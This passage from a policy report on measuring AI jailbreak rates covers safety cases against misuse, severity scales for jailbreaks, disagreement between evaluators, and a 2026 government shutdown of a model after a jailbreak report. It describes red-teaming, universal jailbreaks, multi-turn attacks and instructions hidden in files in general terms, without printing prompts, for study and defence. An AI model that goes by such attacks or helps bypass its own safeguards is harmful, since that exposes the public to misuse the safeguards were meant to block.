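Developers call a full argument of this kind a safety case, meaning a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes arguments that a model lacks a dangerous ability from arguments that safeguards keep people from misusing the model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through an argument of the second kind for a hypothetical developer. The attackers in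 this example have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and each spends at least two weeks on the project.

The developer proceeds as follows:

1. Experts on the threat write a set of requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. Red-teamers try to get the requests answered. The developer grades each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's) and plots each tester's total against the time spent on getting past the safeguards.
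3. The developer adds the cost of account bans. Testers keep their accounts, but each would-be ban adds time to their record. A separate team measures how much time a ban would cost.
4. The developer combines the curves into an estimate of *E*(*r*), the time an attacker must spend evading safeguards to get *r* requests answered.
5. A mathematical model of the attackers converts this delay into a risk.

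The risk in any one situation is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a success, *p*(*t*) is the chance that someone who invests time *t* succeeds, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest. The developer calculates *R* for the guarded assistant and subtracts *R* for a world without the assistant. (The printed formula for a world without the assistant contains the curve for the unguarded one, apparently by mistake.)

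Safeguards enter the model only as a delay. If an attacker makes *Q* requests per week to an unguarded model, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* weeks. With safeguards, the attacker needs *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) weeks to reach the same chance of success:

*p*_guarded(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unguarded(*r*/*Q*).

In an invented example, a project needs 100 answers at five a week, which takes 20 weeks, and then succeeds 10% of the time. Red-teamers find that evading the safeguards would add 30 weeks. If 30% of novices would persist for 20 weeks but only 3% for 50 weeks, the safeguards cut the share of attempts that succeed from 3% to 0.3%. If 15% would persist for 50 weeks, the share falls only to 1.5%. The red team's result is the same in both cases, but the remaining risk differs by a factor of five.

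The estimated harm therefore depends heavily on how long attackers would persist. The developer has to survey experts to estimate this, along with the number of attempts and the damage. The model rests on six assumptions, including that attempts are independent and that the assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions are false but argue that a developer can choose cautious versions of all six.

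They also assume that the red-teamers are more skilled than the novices, so the measured delay should, if anything, underestimate the delay novices would face. No test can rule out a stronger attack, but this approach is reasonable because the developer needs to outlast only novices, not the best attacker. It fails if an expert publishes a jailbreak that novices can copy.

The hypothetical developer therefore keeps testing after release. Red-teamers search social media and black markets for new methods, and the developer buys jailbreaks that a novice could afford. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to cross the limit because attackers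 still needed time to finish their projects, so a response within a month would be soon enough.

That reasoning doesn't cover harms that take only a few days or a few requests, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem. They also call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". Its main value for a treaty is that two states that accept the same red-team results but reach different risk estimates could trace the difference to a particular input, such as how persistent they assume attackers are.

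### Rating a jailbreak's severity

A safety case estimates the risk from a whole system. When someone reports a particular jailbreak, developers and governments need a quicker judgement. In July 2026, after the dispute over Claude Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with partners in its Glasswing project. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

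- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds it up, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack the jailbreak works on. One that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort, and how little skill with language models, it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
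- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score 0.

The sum determines a level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the level, for instance if the developer has no quick way to fix the jailbreak, but they cannot lower it. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two of the company's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, and help with a database attack that common tutorials already explain is rated CJS-0.

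Adding the scores makes sense if each one is roughly a logarithm, because adding logarithms multiplies the underlying quantities, and the factors that lead from a bypass to harm mostly multiply. But a sum can't represent a factor of zero, so a jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new could still score points for being broad, easy and public. The scale therefore has a special rule that any jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0, with no further scoring.

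Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the capability gain is zero, because every scanner already detects it.

The bypass rate is not one of the four axes that determine the severity level, but reliability counts indirectly. If a jailbreak produces many wrong answers, the attacker needs an expert to sort the right ones from the wrong ones, which lowers the capability gain. A jailbreak with a low success rate could still have a high severity level if its few successes were valuable enough.

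CNAS had proposed its own four axes a week or so earlier. They overlap with Anthropic's but aren't identical.

| What the assessor judges | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request it works on | Breadth | Universality |
| Whether it survives long conversations and agentic work | No separate axis | Depth |
| How much work it takes to use | Ease of weaponisation | Partly under diffusion |
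| Who can obtain it | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that works for one question may fail in a project that takes hundreds of steps. But experts may overcome this difficulty easily. CNAS cites Anthropic's report that AISI found a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to agentic work within days. CNAS's axes also apply to all subjects, while Anthropic's scale covers only cyberattacks, but CNAS proposes no scores or way of combining the axes. It asks the government to match its response to a jailbreak's severity, from having the developer patch it to cutting off public access.

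### When other tools catch up

Both proposals compare a jailbreak with what attackers can already do, but some scales don't. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from the bounty programme 0DIN, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10 on how many models they affect, how many subjects they work on and how dangerous the outputs are. The score need not fall when the same help becomes available elsewhere. This makes it easier to reproduce, because assessors don't have to agree on what attackers can already do, but it can overstate the harm by ignoring those alternatives.

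The comparison matters most in fields that change quickly. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that a cyber capability that is advanced today may later become ordinary defensive practice. A treaty limit on bypass rates could then become stricter than necessary, even if the model and the limit stayed the same.

For a long project, however, a jailbreak could become more dangerous as public tools improve, until those tools can do nearly everything. In the invented project with eight steps, an attacker could complete each step alone half the time, and the model added 4.1 attacks a year. If public tools raise that chance to 90%, the model adds about 16, because many more attackers need help with only one or two steps. At 99% it adds 2.7, and at 100% it adds nothing. Finding Log4Shell is a single task that scanners now do completely, so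 the severity of a jailbreak that helps with it falls to zero.

The choice of baseline also affects who is held responsible. If ten companies' models can all be jailbroken to give the same help, each company can truthfully report that its model adds nothing to what the other nine provide, even though securing all ten would make attacks harder. A treaty could avoid this problem by measuring every model against what attackers could do without any of them, but it would then hold a developer responsible for help that people could easily get elsewhere.

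## Do different evaluators get the same number?

FAR.AI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) both attacked GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 and got nearly opposite results. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI reports that none of its attacks succeeded and that it found no universal jailbreak for less than an estimated $14,000. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of its testing.

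Both results can be correct. AISI's testers had inside information on the safeguards, while FAR.AI was estimating what a jailbreak would cost an attacker. The two organisations also define a universal jailbreak differently, and they may not have attacked the same version of the system. But two states that each relied on a different evaluator would have disagreed about whether the model was secure.

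One evaluator can rank several models more easily than two evaluators can agree on a rate. FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions and jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Even if its cost estimates are all too high or all too low, a gap of more than 40 times between models probably reflects a real difference. But a treaty limit would apply to the rate itself, so evaluators would have to agree on the rate.

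### What both evaluators must hold fixed

Two evaluators can use the same requests and attack and still get different rates, because other settings also affect the result. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists many of these settings. It is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes in nine countries and the European Union.

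- **Model version and provider.** Two companies can host the same open-weight model and get different behaviour from it, for example because one stores the parameters less precisely to save memory.
- **System prompt.** These are the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that this Chinese model's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt its developer had supplied. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests AI for the US government.
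- **Sampling settings.** Temperature matters most, but a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers, partly because providers process requests in batches.
- **Language.** A model may refuse a request in one language and answer it in another.
- **Turns and tools.** Cisco, which sells AI security products, attacked 15 models with single prompts and then over whole conversations. The success rate on Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18% to 73%, while the rate on Nova Lite fell by 35 points.
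- **Attempt budget and judge.** Changing either one can multiply the rate, even when the model and the attack stay the same.

### Three institutes and one model

The network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, tried an exercise of this kind in late 2024. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. They used ordinary ability tests, not harmful requests, so the results show how well the institutes could reproduce a simple measurement.

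| Test | Singapore | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, first results | 89.9% | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 96.4% ± 0.5 |
| School mathematics, after corrections | 96.2% | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 96.4% ± 0.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5% | 73.3% ± 0.4 | 82.7% ± 0.3 |

In mathematics, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same eight examples, but their first results differed by 6.5 points. After sharing code and reading each other's logs, the institutes traced the differences to their limits on answer length and to how their programs extracted the final answer from the text.

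A mistake of this size would matter more in a bypass test, where the rates are usually lower. Singapore's first result implies the model got 10.1% of the questions wrong, and the corrected result implies 3.8%. If a similar fault affected a count of harmful answers, a system could appear to fail more than twice as often as it does.

The reading scores differ because the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The American institute gave detailed instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the other two did neither. The American and British scores are 9.4 points apart, while their stated errors combine to 0.5 points (√(0.3² + 0.4²)). Those errors don't include the effect of the prompt, so a reader who saw only one of the scores would trust it far too much.

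### Ten languages

The network's next exercise did test safeguards. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages by institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, Singapore's institute ran the models, and people in each institute checked an automatic judge's verdicts in the languages they knew.

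Averaged over the languages, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Results in other languages were usually somewhat worse than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 points of it. On privacy, however, English was up to 14 points behind the best other language. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of the jailbreak prompts acceptably.

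Some of these differences may come from the test. The Malay translation of a request about handwriting changed "forge" to "copy", which made the request more innocent. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers partly by Canadian law, under which T. S. Eliot's copyright expired in 2016, so a prompt about copying *The Waste Land* no longer asked for anything illegal. French and English reviewers also disagreed about whether answers with similar content gave enough detail to be harmful. Still, Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote.

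Japan and Australia also ran the models themselves, in Japanese and Mandarin, to see whether a different computing set-up affected the results. On the jailbreaking prompts, Japan reported that attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. In the joint results, the worst model in Japanese failed roughly 50% of the time. Differences in the runs or the grading could explain the gap between Japan's figure and the joint one. On another set of 48 prompts, Japan found 91.7% of answers acceptable in Japanese and 89.6% in English, a difference of one answer.

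Most of the published results come from a single run. The institutes had compared three runs in English and two in Japanese and judged them consistent enough. According to the Japanese team, the human reviewers could see the automatic judge's verdict, so their labels may agree with it more than independent labels would. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that reviewers interpreted answers differently even within one language, despite detailed guides.

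A later exercise extended the work to agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of fraud and leaks of private information, led by Singapore, and cybersecurity tests led by Britain. An agent passed a malicious task only if it refused outright. On harmless tasks with malicious instructions hidden in a file, it also failed if it refused the harmless part. Unlike a bypass rate, this scoring penalises a system that refuses everything.

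These exercises gave the institutes practice in working together, but only limited evidence that they would get the same results working separately. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examined what each member did in the three exercises and found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute progressed from labelling answers to designing new tasks, but the published record doesn't show it running a model. In the multilingual exercise, at most two institutes ran the models in any one language, so ten governments can sign a result that only one of them measured.

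### What the network agreed in Seoul

The network met again in Seoul in July 2026, as it completed its first best-practice document, a guide to automated evaluation. Under the guide, evaluators should apply the same scoring rules to every model, keep a full record of inputs and outputs, and note the exact versions of the model and the code. They should tune their prompts on one set of questions and report results on another. Before a full run, they should check that their results roughly match the developer's published scores, a check that might have exposed Singapore's problem early.

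All of this would help in measuring bypass rates, but the guide explicitly excludes safeguard testing, including automated refusal tests. Under the guide, evaluators should record whether safeguards were on and which jailbreaks they tried. The members have therefore agreed on how to measure a model's capabilities, but not on how to measure its bypass rate.

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists three questions on which members of an international network published their own views. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole system rather than the model alone, and France's discussed what to prioritise when money and time are short. Canada's discussed how much evaluators should disclose. It favours openness about methods but would withhold sensitive details, including what testers learn about jailbreaks. Withholding those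 details is sensible, but other laboratories can't repeat a jailbreak test without knowing which jailbreak was used. The network's next guidance will give particular attention to agents' capabilities.

### One government tests another country's models

China isn't a member of the network, so the main official results on Chinese models come from a rival government, the United States. In September 2025, the US standards agency NIST published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. When CAISI, which is part of NIST, applied a common jailbreaking technique to openly malicious requests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models.

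The 86-point gap is far larger than the differences between the institutes in the pilot, so small faults in method are unlikely to explain it, but a difference between the systems could. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran downloaded copies of the models instead of using the developers' services. That can't be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose parameters aren't public. If those models came with their developers' filters, CAISI was comparing filtered systems with an unfiltered one. Filters made a very large difference in OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol. The pooled figure of 8% also doesn't show how gpt-oss did on its own, and gpt-oss would be the fairest comparison because it is an open-weight model too.

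Others objected to the framing. The announcement quotes the US Commerce Secretary saying that "American AI dominates" and presents the evaluation as part of the president's AI plan. *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, an opinion essay, accuses NIST of turning open science into a security scare and points out that the evaluation found no malicious code or backdoors in the models. This is a fair objection to calling the models hostile, but it doesn't affect the jailbreak rate.

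Later tests support part of CAISI's finding. In *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI reports attacking a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, through DeepSeek's own service, with whatever filters the company used in place. Three kinds of attack succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area. The weakness may be specific to DeepSeek rather than common to Chinese models. TELUS Digital, a technology company, found that the Chinese models in its sample did 7.7 points worse than the Western ones, but almost all of the gap disappeared once it accounted for more of the Chinese models being small.

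CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 in July 2026 was more careful about these differences. CAISI reported that the American models ran with their system safeguards on, while it ran the Chinese models on its own servers without any. It warned that tests through the Chinese companies' services might give different results. It also reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check the set-up. GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests even with a jailbreak, but it never refused on ten longer tasks that involved building an exploit. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models and more often than the American ones.

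The cyber test had only 30 requests, so each answer moves the rate by 3.3 percentage points. CAISI also tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and reported the most effective one. Choosing the best of many on a small test can inflate the rate. If all 30 jailbreaks worked 10% of the time and their results were independent, the best would succeed on about 22% of the 30 requests on average, by luck alone. Another laboratory that tested that jailbreak on new requests would get about 10%. CAISI avoided this problem in its separate test of attacks that hijack agents, where it chose the best attack on one set of cases and measured it on another. CAISI does not mention such a split in its description of the jailbreak test.

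### An industry standard

MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* presents the consortium's AILuminate jailbreak benchmark as the first industry-standard way to measure how much an attack weakens a system. Version 0.5 grades each system's safety on plain requests, then applies publicly known attacks and grades the answers by the same rules. The difference between the two grades is the resilience gap, which Maple and colleagues also report for version 1.0.

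All 39 systems in version 0.5 did worse under attack, according to MLCommons. In version 1.0 some models did better, so even the broad conclusion that attacks make every system less safe didn't hold across versions. MLCommons withheld the names of the systems in version 0.5, so nobody else can test the same systems and compare results. The jailbreak tests were only in English, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, although the plain safety tests also covered French and Chinese.

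Grading against a shared reference system could help different evaluators agree. In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a grade of "Very Good" means somewhat better than a reference system. If two laboratories test the same reference system, each can report its other results relative to that one. This removes errors that affect every system equally, but not errors that vary between systems, such as when a judge often misgrades one model's responses because of their style.

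The authorised reviewers of version 1.0 can recalculate its rate from the stored answers, but this only checks the arithmetic. A second laboratory would have to collect new answers and grade them itself to check the measurement.

### When the system changes after the test

Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can repeat a test on the same parameters years later, but a closed system can change without notice. The developer can retrain the model, edit the system prompt, make a classifier stricter or block a newly reported jailbreak, and customers may still see the same name. Blocking a jailbreak lowers the bypass rate, while loosening a classifier to stop it from refusing harmless questions may raise it.

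Anthropic announced its August 2026 change to Fable 5's biology classifier. If a developer doesn't announce a change, testers have to detect it by repeating the test, which takes many requests when the bypass rate is low. At the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 435 requests in each of the two tests to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 requests in each, so a rate that low could double between two ordinary tests without anyone noticing.

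The judge can also change if it is a model that another company hosts. To check for this, testers can keep a set of old answers and have the judge grade them again each time they run the test. If the verdicts on the old answers change, the judge accounts for at least part of any change in the rate.

A published rate needs a date and a version number for the whole system, including its classifiers and system prompt. Only the developer can supply that version number, and an outsider can't easily confirm it.

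### What would give the rate a stated error

Chemists and engineers have a standard way to find out how far to trust a measurement. They send identical samples to many laboratories and compare the results. The analysis separates two kinds of variation: *s*_r, the standard deviation when one laboratory repeats its own test, and *s*_L, the standard deviation between laboratories. The total is

*s*_R = √(*s*_r² + *s*_L²).

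Testing more requests reduces *s*_r, the variation within a laboratory, but not *s*_L, the variation between laboratories. If a laboratory measures a bypass rate of 2% on 10,000 independent requests, the standard error from sampling is only 0.14 percentage points. But if results differ between laboratories with a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% range that includes both sources of variation is about 2 points either way, and testing a million requests would hardly narrow it.

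The reading scores in the pilot had a standard deviation of 4.7 points between institutes, more than ten times the errors the institutes stated. Because only three institutes took part, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about half to six times the measured value. If all ten members of the network took part, that range would narrow to between 0.7 and 1.8 times the measured value.

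For a bypass rate, such a comparison would need several laboratories to run the same frozen system separately, each with its own staff and computers, and to report their results before seeing anyone else's. It would have to show four things:

1. Each laboratory gets nearly the same rate when it repeats its own test.
2. The laboratories agree with one another within a known margin, on systems with very low rates as well as high ones. A margin measured near 50% shows little about a limit of 0.1%.
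3. They also agree with the truth. If every laboratory uses the same faulty judge, they can all report the same wrong rate. An organiser could check this by secretly replacing a known share of a model's refusals with harmful answers and seeing whether the laboratories find that share.
4. The margin holds for new attacks and new versions of the system, or the laboratories repeat the comparison whenever these change.

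This works only when every laboratory follows the same instructions, so the stated error would apply to a fixed set of attacks. If the laboratories devised their own attacks, their results would differ because some teams are better at breaking systems than others. Averaging those results would understate what a skilled attacker can do. If nine teams fail and the tenth breaks the system on 80% of requests, the average is 8%, but the best estimate of a skilled attacker's success rate is at least 80%.

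## What happened when a government acted on a jailbreak report?

In June 2026 the United States forced Claude Fable 5, a leading model, offline over a jailbreak report. The controls lasted 18 days. No public account of the report includes a bypass rate.

### From release to shutdown

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public, with safeguards meant to block its most dangerous hacking abilities. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for developers to show advanced models to the government before release. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials had told Anthropic that this release would be the order's first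 test case. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reconstruct what followed. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about another subject, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of Anthropic's competitors.

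On June 12 the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even someone living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

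Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick based the order on a 2018 export-control law and cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick's letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It also doubts that the law applies, because the rules cover the "release" of technology, and a Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the model's parameters.

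### What each side claimed

David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that a highly credible partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had found the jailbreak. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down ...* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Sacks also said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. If they were right, anyone with an account could have used abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, and a government would have good reason to act before someone did.

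Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, the company called the bypass narrow. It said the government had provided only "verbal evidence" of the bypass, but that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order. It also said the demonstration it had reviewed identified a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without any bypass. A source close to the company denied that it had refused to fix anything.

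On June 30 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which the June 12 statement had not mentioned. All eight other models that Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much less capable Haiku 4.5.

About 80 outside cybersecurity executives and specialists sided with Anthropic in an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that the models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order took the best tools away from defenders, according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. The security expert Alex Stamos, quoted in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), said that only the Mythos models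 could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the outputs in the Amazon report were not dangerous in themselves, since an attacker could have got them elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about how much the bypass could unlock, because a demonstration shows only the minimum. To find out whether the technique could unlock more, testers would have to try it on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its post gives no results from such a test. The officials who said the technique opened the model's full abilities offered no public evidence.

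### What nobody established in public

Amazon's researchers described the bypass in an unpublished paper, according to Emerging Pictures' *Cybersecurity Experts Warn US Ban on Anthropic's Most Advanced AI Models ...*. Katie Moussouris, who signed the open letter and had read the paper, argued that it did not show a genuine jailbreak. Outsiders therefore had to choose between conflicting accounts from people who had seen the evidence.

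Other important claims are just as hard to check. The officials who mentioned five other companies did not name them. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Nolan notes that it was unclear what evidence supported this suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it. Accounts differ on whether Amazon tested Fable 5 on its own initiative or because the government had asked for feedback.

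In a letter of June 18, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind the decision, and for the names of those who had prepared them. They also asked whether the department had tested other developers' models against the same standard and what would persuade it to lift the controls.

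The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. The administration and Anthropic had already fallen out over military use of the company's models, although Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell whether the same report about another company's model would have had the same result.

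### Acting on an existence proof

The Amazon report showed that some method had, at least once, got Fable 5 to do something its safeguards should have blocked. No public account gives how many requests the researchers tried, how many attempts each one took, or what share succeeded. The two sides had no common scale for severity, and the government had not said in advance what finding would lead it to act.

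Anthropic objected that if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, developers would have to stop releasing new models. Test results support this objection. By the end of 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute had jailbroken every system it had tested, so a rule that permits no jailbreaks would not distinguish well-guarded systems from poorly guarded ones.

The administration may have had a narrower rule in mind. An official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because none exceeded Mythos's level of capability. A government could reasonably tolerate jailbreaks in weaker models but not in models above a certain level of capability. But Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks, and many security experts agree. In practice, the narrower rule would ban the public release of the most capable models.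 There are arguments for such a ban, but they don't depend on the Amazon report, because officials could have predicted before June 9 that someone would find a jailbreak.

A single success can still justify an emergency order if it is serious enough. If a tester had used Fable 5 to take control of a power grid, nobody would have needed to know how often the method worked. The decision here depended on severity, which the two sides disputed. CNAS wrote on June 26, two weeks after the order, that the severity was still contested. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since begun drafting a severity scale.

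### What the 99% measures

Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again, writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place". So the version with fewer safeguards returned first, to users the government had approved. On June 30 Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new safety classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the specific technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases.

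This is a bypass rate below 1% for one known attack, measured after the developer had trained a classifier to stop it. It is useful evidence that the repair worked, but it doesn't show how the system would do against a different attack, or against a version of this one altered to evade the classifier. Fixed attacks had also failed against most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke with adaptive attacks.

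Anthropic doesn't say how many cases it tested. To show that fewer than 1% get through, it would need about 300 independent attempts with no successes, by the rule of three, or more if any succeeded. It also doesn't give the rate before the repair, so readers can't tell how much the classifier helped. Anthropic says that in the few remaining cases the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

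The 99% figure measures only how often Fable 5 withholds the answer. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's own tests could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration, so the user might still get equivalent help from the older model. This fits Anthropic's view that the behaviour was harmless. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, but Anthropic doesn't say how many more.

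Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of the old safeguards that had prompted those controls.

Lutnick did not set a maximum bypass rate when he lifted the controls. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists Anthropic's three commitments in Lutnick's letter: to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, but he set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. Fortune (2026)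 reported that Lutnick publicly said the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

The effects reached other developers too. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

### Who can report a jailbreak

Amazon could take its finding to a cabinet member. Most people who find a jailbreak have far fewer options, and what they may do with the jailbreak depends on the company and the subject. After the suspension, Anthropic opened a programme through which anyone can report cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave compare the programme's terms with those of Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks.

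| | Anthropic's cyber programme | Weapons bounty programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Anyone | Accepted applicants |
| Confidentiality agreement | No | Yes |
| Publishing the finding | Allowed after agreeing the timing | Only with the company's consent |
| Telling other affected developers | Allowed | Legally unclear |
| Payment | No | Yes |

Confidentiality is useful because publishing a working jailbreak before the developer has fixed it could help a terrorist. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but argue that a temporary embargo would be enough, as it long was in software security. They would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. They would also let researchers inform governments and other affected companies. Under the present agreements, someone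 who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may be unable to warn more than one of them.

The companies also grade the reports themselves, often by unpublished rules. A company that advertises how well its model withstood testing has a reason to rate a new jailbreak as minor. Legal liability may add to this, since a written record that a company knew of a danger could later help someone sue it. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, and reports that companies dispute the severity of even its findings and decide for themselves when to fix them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their grading rules and let an independent expert hear appeals. A company could overrule the expert only if senior managers approved, and it would publish how often it did so.

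Anthropic was also grading itself when it assessed the Amazon report, and its two newest models were offline at the time. It named the models that it said could reproduce the results, which made its claim specific enough to test, but a tester would need the Amazon report.

Google objects to such programmes because it says fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The Fable 5 repair, which took under three weeks, suggests that a developer can at least stop a particular technique quickly. Google may still be right that the underlying weakness will take much longer to fix, but that is no reason to refuse reports. Instead of running such a programme, Google relies on the feedback buttons and forms in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the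 forms, they found nowhere to describe a method and no assurance that anyone would respond.

### A clearing-house for jailbreaks

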